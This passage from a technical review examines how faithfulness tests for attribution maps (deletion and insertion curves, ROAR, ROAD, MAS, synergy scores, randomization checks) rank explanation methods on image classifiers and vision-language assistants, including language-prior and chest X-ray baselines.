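The first map ranks higher on probability, with a rescaled deletion area of 0.30 against 0.37, but the second ranks higher on log-probability, with 0.51 against 0.60. The rankings differ because the fall from 0.18 to 0.02 is large on the log scale and small on the probability scale. If the only alternative answer is "No", deleting regions in the first map's order changes the answer after one region, while the second map's order takes two, so counting changed answers gives the same ranking as probability.

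A method can also lose an advantage when the test counts changed answers instead of recording probability. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested text-only language models. One of their baselines, Value Zeroing, blanks each token's representation and measures the effect on the prediction. They argue that it should in theory be unbeatable if the test records probability, but not if the test counts changed answers. In their deletion test on Mistral-7B, which counted changed answers, Value Zeroing scored 0.283 and raw attention scored 0.302, averaged over three datasets, where higher is better. They did not publish the same comparison with probabilities, so the result is consistent with a reversal in ranking but does not establish one.

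Long answers bring a further choice. *Tracing the Evidence* scores a whole chain of reasoning, which can run to 2,048 tokens, by the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

$$f(X) = \exp\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid X, \text{earlier tokens}) \right)$$

This makes answers of different lengths comparable, but it can hide a large change in an important token. If the probability of one token in a 300-token answer falls from 0.9 to 0.001 and the rest don't change, *f* drops by only about 2%. The right ranking can therefore be quite different for a map of the full response and a map of its final answer.

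### Removing the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked regions first

Some papers remove the lowest-ranked regions first and rate a map higher if the score stays high. With the same fill, this produces the same area as insertion, so choosing whether to remove the highest- or lowest-ranked regions first means choosing between deletion and insertion.

In Vandersmissen and Oramas's standard test, integrated gradients ranked first of eight methods on deletion but seventh on insertion. They conclude that the two curves reflect opposite ideas of a good explanation. Part of their evidence is a correlation of about −0.64 to −0.72 between insertion and deletion scores across images, with both scores aligned so that higher meant better. But this correlation may come from differences in the classifier's confidence. They did not rescale the curves, so an image that the classifier recognizes with high confidence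 will tend to have a large area under both, which is good for insertion and bad for deletion. The change in rank between methods is better evidence, because they tested every method on the same images.

### What happens on assistants

*Tracing the Evidence* varies several of these choices on assistants. It introduces VTRACE, a method for following evidence through a chain of reasoning. A matrix *Ŵ* scores how much each token contributes directly to each later one. VTRACE then adds up the indirect routes as well, such as an image patch that influenced the word "badge", which in turn influenced the answer:

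$$R = \gamma \hat{W} + \gamma^2 \hat{W}^2 + \gamma^3 \hat{W}^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma \hat{W})^{-1} - I$$

The weight γ, set to 1 by default, controls how much longer routes count, and *I* is here the identity matrix.

The main experiment compares VTRACE with seven other methods on Qwen3-VL-8B and six visual reasoning benchmarks. The test blurs image patches, working through the ranking in at most 20 steps. The paper reports ordinary insertion and deletion areas, which it calls RISE scores after the paper that introduced them, and MAS scores, which also account for the sizes of the attributions. The experiment was run twice, once removing only image tokens and once removing image and question tokens ranked together.

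VTRACE came first in all 48 comparisons on this model, so its lead does not depend on any of these choices. The order below it does. Each row here changes one setting and reverses two methods:

| Methods and benchmark | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout and AttnLRP, MMMU, image only | Insertion: 0.627 and 0.612 | Deletion: 0.444 and 0.419 |
| AttnLRP and IFR, MathVista, image-only deletion | RISE: 0.358 and 0.363 | MAS: 0.521 and 0.499 |
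| HETA and attention rollout, MMMU-Pro, RISE insertion | Image only: 0.542 and 0.604 | Image and question: 0.558 and 0.554 |

IFR traces contributions through the model's layers, and HETA adds second-order terms to gradients. The first reversal is part of a pattern. In the image-only test, attention rollout ranked sixth on RISE deletion on all six benchmarks. On insertion it never ranked lower than fifth, and it ranked second on two benchmarks. Its top patches seem to be enough to restore the response, although the model can often produce the response without them.

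Unlike the image-only test, the joint test measures how well a method balances its image scores against its text scores. VTRACE multiplies all its image scores by one factor so that their total, relative to the text, matches the measured influence of the image. Without this step, its average joint insertion area worsens from 0.610 to 0.602 and its deletion area from 0.187 to 0.200. The image-only results stay the same because the factor doesn't change the order of the patches.

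VTRACE's lead is less secure on other models. With InternVL3.5-8B on the VisualPuzzles benchmark, attention rollout beat VTRACE on image-only insertion, 0.622 to 0.617, while VTRACE had the better (lower) deletion score, 0.239 to 0.270. On the 2-billion-parameter version, HETA beat VTRACE on joint insertion for MMStar.

The test forces every curve to be monotone, which makes the tables harder to interpret. Deletion scores can't rise as the test proceeds, and insertion scores can't fall. This lowers deletion areas and raises insertion areas even for a random map, so a random map would score higher on insertion than on deletion on average. ReAGent, the weakest method in many of the columns, scored 0.505 on insertion and 0.458 on deletion for MMStar. That gap of 0.047 might be no larger than a random map's, but the tables include no random map for comparison.

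The test also ranks tokens by the absolute size of their scores, so it removes patches with strongly negative scores among the first. Negative scores count as evidence against the answer, so removing these patches should make the answer more likely. AttnLRP can produce negative scores and VTRACE cannot, so this rule may put AttnLRP at a disadvantage. Vandersmissen and Oramas set negative scores to zero before testing.

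*Tracing the Evidence* uses the same fill and stepping rule throughout, so its tables cannot show whether a black or inpainted fill would produce the same ranking on a vision-language assistant.

### Why dense maps lose

A dense map spreads its scores over many regions, often with small differences between them. If three patches score 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, an error of 0.02 in each score can put them in any order. If they score 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05, the same error can't change the order. A curve that uses only the order counts the swaps in the dense map as real mistakes.

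Huang and Chan give this as the reason their own method, Grad-ELLM, did worse on insertion than on their other tests. It produces dense maps of a text prompt because it replaces the usual sharply peaked attention weights with flatter ones. They also ran it with the original weights, which partly tests the explanation. On Llama-3.1-8B the flatter version was worse, with 0.269 against 0.284 on deletion (higher is better here) and 0.175 against 0.158 on insertion (lower is better). On Mistral-7B the two versions were about equal, at 0.271 and 0.270 on deletion and 0.174 and 0.176 on insertion. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The argument is not specific to text, and a deletion curve for an image has the same weakness.

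Tests that use the sizes of the scores can err in the other direction. An earlier metric, Soft-NS, keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and measures how well the prediction is preserved. A dense map keeps more words, which makes the test easier. On film reviews with Llama, random scores ranked second of eight methods. They kept 80 words on average, compared with about 20 for the gradient methods. Huang and Chan correct this by raising every map's scores to whatever power makes the expected number of kept words equal. With this correction, random scores ranked last on the same data.

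### Attempts at repair

The most thorough way to address the unfamiliar-input problem is to train a network on the altered images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues did this with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The tester removes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the result, and records how far its accuracy falls. Since the new network has trained on images with pixels removed, a fall in accuracy is more likely to mean that information is missing.

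Retraining takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and each removal level. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to cover eight methods at five levels with three repeats, so it used the small images of CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet. Doing the same with an assistant of several billion parameters would take far more compute.

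ROAR tests whether the removed pixels held information that a retrained network could use, though the original network may have used something else. Hooker and colleagues note that when features are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

ROAD avoids the retraining. A uniform fill can leak information through the shape of the removed region. If a map marks a tennis racket exactly, for example, deleting those pixels leaves a grey patch in the shape of a racket. ROAD instead fills in the missing pixels by solving a system of linear equations that relates each one to its neighbours, and adds some noise, so the outline is harder to see. With this fill, the rankings of methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the lowest-ranked were removed first. This is good evidence that retraining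 adds little once the fill is better.

It is weaker evidence that either ranking is right. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD share a persistent bias towards blurry maps, which is consistent with SmoothGrad's rise from last to third after blurring. Vandersmissen and Oramas add that ROAD takes much longer to run than plain deletion and that its results closely track those of deletion with a blurred fill.

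Another approach accepts an imperfect fill and tries to limit its effect on the ranking. Bluecher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) argue for this in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, where pixel flipping is the ordered removal and the occlusion strategy is the fill. The insertion-minus-deletion score suggests how this can work. If a fill lowers the model's output by the same amount for every partly covered image, the areas under the insertion and deletion curves shrink equally and their difference stays the same. Real fills won't have such a uniform effect, because scattered holes do more damage than compact ones, so the subtraction can only partly help.

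Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, measured how much subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score helps. They replaced the usual fill with random noise and correlated the old rankings with the new. On ImageNet with the classifier ResNet-101, the correlation was 0.495 for insertion, 0.369 for deletion and 0.600 for the difference. On aerial photographs with the same classifier, it was 0.056, 0.131 and 0.131. Subtraction made the ranking steadier on ordinary photographs but barely helped on the aerial ones.

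Walker and colleagues' own repair is MAS, for magnitude aligned scoring. It asks for the sizes of the attributions to match the changes in the model's score. If *r*ₖ is the rescaled score after step *k* and *m*ₖ is the share of the map's total that is visible at that step, the scores are

$$\text{MAS}_{\text{ins}} = \text{area}\bigl( r_k - |r_k - m_k| \bigr), \qquad \text{MAS}_{\text{del}} = \text{area}\bigl( r_k + |r_k - m_k| \bigr)$$

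In the four-region example, the map with the order A, B, C, D had a deletion area of 0.275. If its attributions are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the share of attribution still visible falls exactly as the model's score does, so there is no penalty. If they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the order is the same but the MAS deletion score worsens to 0.375.

The penalty can reverse the ranking of two methods. For a picture of a warplane, a variant of integrated gradients had an insertion area of 0.992, and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that produces very sharp maps, had 0.975. Subtracting penalties of 0.183 and 0.067 respectively left integrated gradients with a score of 0.809 and guided backpropagation with 0.908.

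There are two reasons to doubt that this is an improvement. First, MAS treats contributions as additive, but redundant evidence isn't. When either of two cups is enough to support "Yes", a map that gives each cup half the credit seems right, but MAS penalizes it on both curves. Second, MAS consistently ranked guided backpropagation first of three methods on ResNet-101, and Vandersmissen and Oramas cite earlier work showing that this method partly reconstructs the image instead of explaining the prediction. MAS favors sharp maps with little noise, which is close to favoring plausible ones.

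### Whether the metrics agree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues used ideas from psychological testing to examine the metrics. They checked whether a metric ranks the methods similarly from image to image. They also checked whether different metrics give similar scores to the maps of one method, as they should if they all measure faithfulness, and whether the scores of different methods rise and fall together across images. Walker and colleagues cite this work as showing that existing deletion and insertion metrics are not consistent enough across images or fills.

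Their own figures for agreement between images support that. The figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. On ImageNet, ordinary insertion scored 0.479 with ResNet-101 and only 0.128 with a vision transformer, even though one of the three maps in that test was random. A reliable ranking therefore needs many images. MAS raised the two figures to 0.634 and 0.491. Some of that gain may come from the size penalty, which depends partly on how a method typically spreads its scores and so varies less between images.

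Vandersmissen and Oramas found correlations of 0.775 to 0.966 across fills and region sizes, and concluded that these choices have limited impact on the ranking. But their correlations appear to compare images within one method, and these can stay high even when the ranking of methods changes. For integrated gradients, deletion and ROAD scores correlate at 0.78 across images, yet switching from deletion to ROAD moves the method from first to seventh.

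Agreement is only a minimum requirement. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) explains that a measure has to be reliable to be valid, but can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing.

*Tracing the Evidence* compares explanation methods for assistants on six benchmarks, which gives a rough check of whether the ranking depends on the data. For image-only RISE insertion on Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE came first on all six, but AttnLRP, FlashTrace and attention rollout each came second on two. Only large differences between methods seem to hold when the data changes.

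### What a paper has to state

Someone who wants to check a ranking needs to know at least the following settings.

- **Target score:** the exact answer or span, whether the score is a probability, a log-probability or a count of changed answers, how it combines tokens, and whether the tester rescaled the curves or forced them to be monotone.
- **Fill:** the colour or the method, for both curves, and the strength of any blur. Vandersmissen and Oramas, for example, specify a Gaussian kernel of size 11 with a standard deviation of 5.
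- **Regions and steps:** the size and shape of a region, the number of regions per step, and the share of the image that the reported area covers.
- **Order:** which end of the ranking goes first, how the test breaks ties, and what it does with negative scores.
- **Inputs:** whether question tokens are in the ranking, and what replaces them.
- **Comparison:** the model, the images and any filter on them, the variation between images, and the score of a random map under the same settings.

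## When the answer can be guessed without the image

A deletion curve can fall only if the target score depends on the image. When the model has a strong language prior, hiding regions changes the score little, so the curves for good and bad maps move closer together.

In the four-region example, the better map had a deletion area of 0.275 and the worse one 0.7875, on a scale where the emptied image scored 0 and the intact image 1. Suppose the model can almost guess the answer, so that the emptied image gives it a probability of 0.9 and the intact image a probability of 1.0. Every raw probability is then 0.9 plus a tenth of the old score:

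$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.275 = 0.9275, \qquad 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.7875 = 0.97875$$

The gap between the maps shrinks from 0.5125 to 0.05125, although neither map has changed.

Rescaling the curves restores the gap because it divides by 0.1, the difference between the scores for the intact and emptied images, but it also multiplies every disturbance by ten. If a grey square lowers the probability by 0.02 only because it looks odd, the rescaled score drops by 0.2. If the emptied image scored 0.990 and the intact one 0.991, the same disturbance would shift the rescaled score by 20, and a few such questions can outweigh all the others in an average. If the emptied image scores higher than the intact one, the denominator is negative and the rescaled areas rank the maps in reverse.

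Averaging the raw areas avoids these problems but makes results from different models hard to compare. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows with toy models that the best and worst scores any ranking could reach on a related measure depend on the model's inner workings. A method can therefore look more faithful on one model than on another for that reason alone.

### How much models can answer from text

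*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, on questions from six widely used visual benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. This ratio somewhat overstates the effect because it includes lucky guesses. On four-option questions, a model that scores 75% with the image would keep a third of that accuracy by guessing at random.

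How the tester removes the image also matters. When Asadi and colleagues told a model that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell markedly. Such a baseline may underestimate how much the model's prior supports an answer during a deletion test, when the model gets a blurred image without being warned.

Some benchmarks are harder to guess than others. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, assigned to the correct answer. On CV-Bench it averaged 47.3%, compared with 41.8% for uniform guessing. The average rose to 60.3% after the model had trained on the text and answers of other questions from the same benchmark. One pattern it could learn is that books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them. On MMStar the model scored 24.2% before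 training and 29.5% after, with chance at 25%.

Low accuracy without the image doesn't guarantee steep curves, because the curves measure the model's confidence in its own answer. Suppose a model answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.95 to any question about an object when the image is blank. On a benchmark with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers, its accuracy without images is 50%. But whenever it also answers "Yes" with the real image, the deletion curve will be almost flat, so even a balanced benchmark can contain many questions that are useless for testing a map.

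### Separate rankings for regions and words

Ky and colleagues, who used the tennis-racket example to criticize deletion tests, compared eight methods and a random control on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a 2-billion-parameter InternVL. The questions came from CV-Bench, MMStar and RePOPE, a corrected set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. They chose these three because the benchmarks' designers had tried to suppress language priors.

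Each method scored both the image patches and the words of the question. Ky and colleagues calculated one insertion-minus-deletion score for the patches, with the question intact, and another for the words, with the image intact. They replaced patches with a heavily blurred copy and words with padding tokens, which carry no content. These are some of the image scores on RePOPE:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL |
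|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.002 | 0.141 | 0.211 |
| AttnLRP | −0.001 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| TAM | 0.002 | −0.076 | −0.033 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.007 | −0.133 | −0.062 |
| Random | −0.002 | 0.003 | −0.004 |

On LLaVA-1.5, the test clearly separates the methods, with rollout scoring well above random and TAM and LLaVA-CAM scoring below it. On Qwen2.5-VL, the test does not separate them, since all eight methods score within 0.01 of zero on this benchmark and the other two.

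A language prior would explain the zeros, because it flattens the curves and flat curves have equal areas. A technical fault that scrambled the rankings could also explain them, because random rankings average zero even on questions that depend entirely on the image. One such fault would be a mismatch between the cells of the map and the order in which the software stores Qwen's patches. Gong and colleagues found clear differences between methods on the same model, although they tested captions, which depend much more on the image. The scores for the intact and fully blurred images would show which explanation is right.

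Ky and colleagues then compared the image ranking with the text ranking using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across the whole study, τ was −0.06. The nine methods, including the random control, form 36 pairs, so the rankings agreed on 17 and disagreed on 19. They conclude that tests of one input at a time fail.

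The τ of −0.06 does not fit well with their other results. They report a τ of 0.22 for RePOPE and 0.50 for MMStar. Computing τ from their published averages for each method reproduces both values and gives about 0.39 for CV-Bench. Averaging the three benchmarks with equal weight gives 0.44, so the −0.06 must depend on how they pooled the results. Nine methods are also too few for a precise estimate, and even the 0.50 has a p-value of 0.08.

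One of the controls also went wrong. A random order of words should average zero, like a random order of patches, but it scored −0.633 on RePOPE with LLaVA-1.5. RePOPE's questions have almost identical wording, so a fixed random seed may have produced the same order repeatedly. This score needs to be explained before anyone relies on the text scores for that model and benchmark.

A method can rank image regions well and words badly, so even a reliable disagreement between the two rankings would not mean that either test had failed. With LLaVA-1.5 on CV-Bench, rollout scored 0.065 on the image, compared with 0.002 for random, but −0.224 on the words. Someone who only wants to know which regions mattered could still use rollout's image map.

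### The synergy score

Ky and colleagues propose to measure how the image and the words work together. Let *f*(*I*, *T*) be the probability of the answer given image *I* and question *T*, and let *I*ₖ and *T*ₖ be the top-ranked share *k* of the patches and words. With the question intact, hiding the top patches costs

$$f(I, T) - f(I \setminus I_k, T)$$

and with the top words already hidden, it costs

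$$f(I, T \setminus T_k) - f(I \setminus I_k, T \setminus T_k)$$

Subtracting the second from the first tells us how much more the patches matter when the words are there:

$$\text{syn}_{\text{del}}(k) = f(I \setminus I_k, T \setminus T_k) - f(I \setminus I_k, T) - f(I, T \setminus T_k) + f(I, T)$$

If the patches and words each add a fixed amount to the probability, the result is zero. A second version starts with both inputs emptied and reveals the top-ranked parts:

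$$\text{syn}_{\text{ins}}(k) = f(I_k, T_k) - f(I_k, \varnothing) - f(\varnothing, T_k) + f(\varnothing, \varnothing)$$

The synergy score is the mean of the areas under these two curves as *k* goes from 0 to 1.

The idea comes from the Shapley interaction index in game theory. This index takes the same four-term difference for two players, here a group of patches and a group of words, and averages it over every possible combination of the other players. An exact calculation over thousands of patches and words is impossible, so Ky and colleagues reduced the problem to eight players: the top patches, the top words, and six mixed groups of the remaining content. On 200 questions and four methods, the synergy score had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the exact index for these eight players. The score took 11 seconds per question to compute, compared with 281 for the exact index.

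Some of this agreement follows from how the two measures are defined. In the eight-player game, the index gives equal weight, one seventh each, to backgrounds of each size from zero to six groups. The synergy score uses only the backgrounds of zero and six groups, so it already contains two sevenths of the index. The correlation was also 0.90 for the random map. The agreement is good evidence that the synergy score approximates the interaction index, but it doesn't show whether interaction is the right thing to measure.

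The average synergy scores across the three models were:

| Method | CV-Bench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| Attention rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.099 |
| Input × gradient | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.089 |
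| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| TAM | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| Random | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 |

Ky and colleagues conclude that attention-based methods are the most faithful, and that TAM and LLaVA-CAM, two methods designed for assistants, work more like object detectors. With so many questions, the differences from random are statistically clear, but they are small. AttnLRP beats random by only 0.029, while the overall scores have standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.14 across questions.

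The ranking of the methods also changes with the dataset. Gradient-weighted rollout ranks first on CV-Bench and MMStar but sixth of the eight methods on RePOPE. With Qwen2.5-VL on RePOPE, Grad-CAM scores highest (0.079) and rollout lowest of the eight (0.058), barely above random (0.055).

Several methods ran with reduced settings. AttnLRP's developers recommend adding the Gamma rule to reduce noise in the vision layers, but Ky and colleagues left it out because it caused numerical errors. Integrated gradients used only five steps between a black image and the real one, so its results are rough approximations. The third model is given as InternVL-3.5 in the main text, but the checkpoint listed in the appendix is InternVL2-2B. The comparison also leaves out EAGLE and iGOS++, the methods with the strongest deletion and insertion results so far, because they don't score the words.

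### What the synergy score misses

The score behaves quite differently depending on how the answer depends on the two inputs. Suppose a map correctly marks all the decisive patches and all the decisive words, and that the answer has a probability of either 0 or 1:

| What the answer needs | Patches and words hidden | Patches hidden | Words hidden | Nothing hidden | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
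| Patches and words together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Words only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When either the image or the words alone are enough to answer, the perfect map scores 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, while a map that marks only irrelevant patches and words scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Ky and colleagues' score therefore ranks the wrong map above the right one when evidence is redundant, the same case they use to argue against ordinary deletion curves. When the answer needs only the words, the score is zero regardless of which patches the map marks.

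The average scores are positive, so full redundancy of this kind was probably not typical in the data. One likely reason is that the words contain the question. Once the tester has blanked out "Is there a cup on the table?", even a clear picture of a cup gives the model little basis for answering "Yes". Most of a positive score may then reflect the model's need for a question. All maps also share part of the score, because at *k* = 1 everything is hidden and the ranking no longer matters. This explains how a random map can reach 0.073 when the best method reaches only 0.102.

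Measuring interaction is still useful for finding out whether a map identifies evidence that the model combines across image and text. But a high score doesn't mean that the model combined them sensibly. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two models with the same architecture on questions such as how many red squares are left of a blue circle. One had to learn the spatial relation, while the other could just count all the red squares. Both models need the image and the question, but they report that widely used explanation methods failed to distinguish between the two.

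The synergy score also can't show whether the model in the tennis-racket example used the racket as redundant evidence or ignored it. Showing the model a similar photograph without a racket would help distinguish the two. If the model then answered "No", that would mean the image does affect its answer and the racket was probably redundant evidence. If it still answered "Yes", that would suggest it had ignored the racket.

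*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) provides a more general way to sort such cases. It compares the model's answer to each input alone with its answer to both together, and records which inputs give the same answer on their own. This can be only one of the inputs, either of them, or neither, in which case the model needed both. A tester could apply this rule before choosing a score, though the model may not give a meaningful answer to an image without a question.

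### Splitting the questions by image dependence

A simpler remedy is to keep the ordinary deletion test and separate the questions by how much their answers depend on the image. Xing and colleagues discarded questions that a model could answer from a blurred image. *AnswerMap* keeps both groups and reports them separately.

To build its maps, the method cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip on its own, and prompts it to say whether the object in question is present. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of "yes" for row *i* and *q*ⱼ the probability for column *j*, the cell where they cross gets the score *p*ᵢ*q*ⱼ. This takes 16 passes, whereas occlusion on the same grid takes 65. When two separate objects match the question, the map also gives high scores to the two empty cells where one object's row crosses the other's column.

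On Qwen3-VL-4B, its deletion test, which greys out each map's eight highest-scoring cells, changed these percentages of correct answers:

| Map | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Strip map | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| T-MM | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| TAM | 33.2 | 8.8 |
| Random cells | 8.2 | 4.5 |

The strip map's lead over random cells is large and holds on three other models, where greying out the map's cells changed 46–51% of TextVQA answers, compared with 7–10% for random cells. Blurring the cells instead made almost no difference. The lead over occlusion is less secure. It was below one percentage point on each of the other models, so the strip map's main advantage over occlusion there is that it needs fewer passes.

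To split the questions, the test removes the whole image. If a correct answer changes, the image was needed. These are the percentages of TextVQA answers that changed when the test deleted the strip map's region, with random cells as a control for the second group:

| Region deleted | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-30B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip map's region, image needed | 57.4 | 53.8 | 48.4 | 54.5 |
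| Strip map's region, image not needed | 22.0 | 31.1 | 22.2 | 20.6 |
| Random cells, image not needed | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 5.9 |

The map's region matters much more when the image was needed, as it should. The second row is harder to interpret. In about a fifth to a third of these cases, removing part of the image changed the answer even though removing all of it did not. Perhaps the model guesses correctly without an image but answers differently when only the important part is missing. If so, an answer that stays the same without the image does not prove that the model ignored the intact image. The group is also small, since the overall rate of 53.4% implies that it contains only about 11% of the 4-billion-parameter model's correct answers, or roughly 40 questions.

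The strip map may mark the right object even when the model guessed its answer without using the image. If a model answers "Yes" to the kitchen question from habit, it may still recognize the cup when it sees the right strip, and the map will mark the cup. *AnswerMap* reports that the map's highest value was no better than chance at predicting whether an answer needed the image (AUC 0.49, where 0.5 is chance), which fits this concern. The developers argue that a language prior cannot distort the map, because the question is the same for every strip and the prior can only raise or lower the whole map. This is sensible as a claim about the map, and a blank image did produce a flat one, but the argument does not show that the model used the image to reach its answer.

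False answers also depended on the image. On POPE, the original version of RePOPE, Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" 4,006 times, and in 223 of those cases the object was absent. Deleting the map's region changed 69.5% of these false answers, while deleting random cells changed 11.2%. For true answers, the figures were 41.0% and 1.4%. Something in the marked regions, such as a similar-looking object, therefore seems to have contributed to many of the false answers, rather than the language prior alone. False answers were also less stable in general, since random deletions changed them eight times as often as true ones.

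A yes-or-no split throws away information about degree. *To See or To Please* (2026) instead compares the model's complete probability distributions with and without the image, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_a P(a \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) \, \log \frac{P(a \mid \text{image}, \text{question})}{P(a \mid \text{no image}, \text{question})}$$

If removing the image lowers the probability of "Yes" in the kitchen example from 0.90 to 0.88, and "No" has the remaining probability, *D* is about 0.002. If the probability of "Yes" falls to 0.30 instead, *D* is about 0.79. For longer answers, the paper averages *D* over the 30% of tokens where it is largest, so that predictable words don't lower the average. A tester could avoid an arbitrary cutoff by plotting a map's deletion score against *D*.

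### Text-only baselines on chest X-rays

Before testing a map, it makes sense to check that the model uses the image for the task at all, because some assistants, such as LLaVA-RAD, hardly do. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, examined nine systems on 2,575 yes-or-no questions about findings in chest X-rays. For answers that were correct on the original image, they covered the region that radiologists had marked, or an irrelevant region of the same size, and recorded how often the answer changed or stayed the same. Six of the systems illustrate the range (all figures are percentages):

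| System | Accuracy | Changed when marked region covered | Unchanged when irrelevant region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 66.2 | 33.2 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5 | 64.7 | 24.5 | 90.3 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image input) | 60.1 | 0 | 100 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 55.3 | 33.5 | 94.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 51.4 | 0 | 100 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 43.0 | 40.0 | 56.0 |

The text-only MedGemma came within 5.7 points of the best system on the questions both answered. LLaVA-Med receives the X-ray but answered "yes" to almost every question, so a map of its answers could look convincing without explaining how it told one X-ray from another. Mistral's answers changed about as often for an irrelevant region as for the marked one, though this comparison covers only 25 cases.

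The table also shows the limits of comparing accuracy with a text-only model. MedGemma-1.5-4B was less accurate than the text-only version, yet covering the marked region changed a third of its correct answers, so it did use the image, though not very well. A better baseline for a map test is the same model's target score on the emptied image, measured for every question with the same fill used for the curves.

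Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced each X-ray with one from another patient who had the same label, and treated unchanged answers as a sign that the model did not need that particular image. This test is hard to interpret because a model that reads X-rays perfectly would also keep its answer. Using an X-ray with the opposite label would distinguish a model that reads the image from one that answers without it.

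How much the answers depended on the image varied by finding as well as by system. Covering the marked region changed 63.2% of Gemma's correct answers about pneumonia and 27.3% of those about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Covering the region changed none of the answers about atelectasis for the other four systems that used the image, including GPT-5.

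## Replacing trained weights with random ones

The parameter randomization check replaces a model's trained weights with random numbers and keeps the image the same, unlike deletion tests, which alter the image. If a map shows what the trained model used, it should change when the weights are replaced. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this check for image classifiers.

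The test comes in two versions. In cascading randomization, the tester randomizes the output layer first, then each earlier layer in turn, until no trained weights remain. In layer-by-layer randomization, the tester randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others. After each step, the tester makes a new map for the same image and class and compares it with the original. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) mentions shuffling a layer's trained weights as an alternative to drawing new ones. The review also describes a companion test on the training data, which compares a normally trained model with one trained on shuffled labels. This requires training a second model, so it is rarely practical for an assistant.

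Adebayo and colleagues used three measures of similarity. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure to estimate roughly how alike two pictures look. The third measure correlates histograms of edge directions (HOG).

### A map before and after

Suppose two methods give the kitchen photograph the same map, and the tester then randomizes the whole model:

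| Region | Original map | Method 1 after | Method 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Saucer | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Table | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Window | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Wall | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Floor | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Spearman's correlation depends on *d*, the difference between a region's two ranks, and on the number of regions *n*:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

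With method 1, the cup falls from first place to sixth, the saucer falls from second to fourth, the table and window each rise two places, and the floor rises three. The squared differences sum to 25 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 0 + 9 = 46, so ρ = 1 − 276/210 = −0.31. Method 2 gives nearly the same ranking for the randomized model, which has learned nothing, as for the trained one. Only the table and the window swap places, so the sum is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94.

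For two unrelated rankings, ρ has a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 1). This is 0.45 for six regions, so the −0.31 does not mean that method 1 reversed its map. For the 576 patches of LLaVA-1.5, the standard deviation would be 0.04 if the patches were independent, but it is higher because neighbouring patches usually have similar scores.

### What the check found on classifiers

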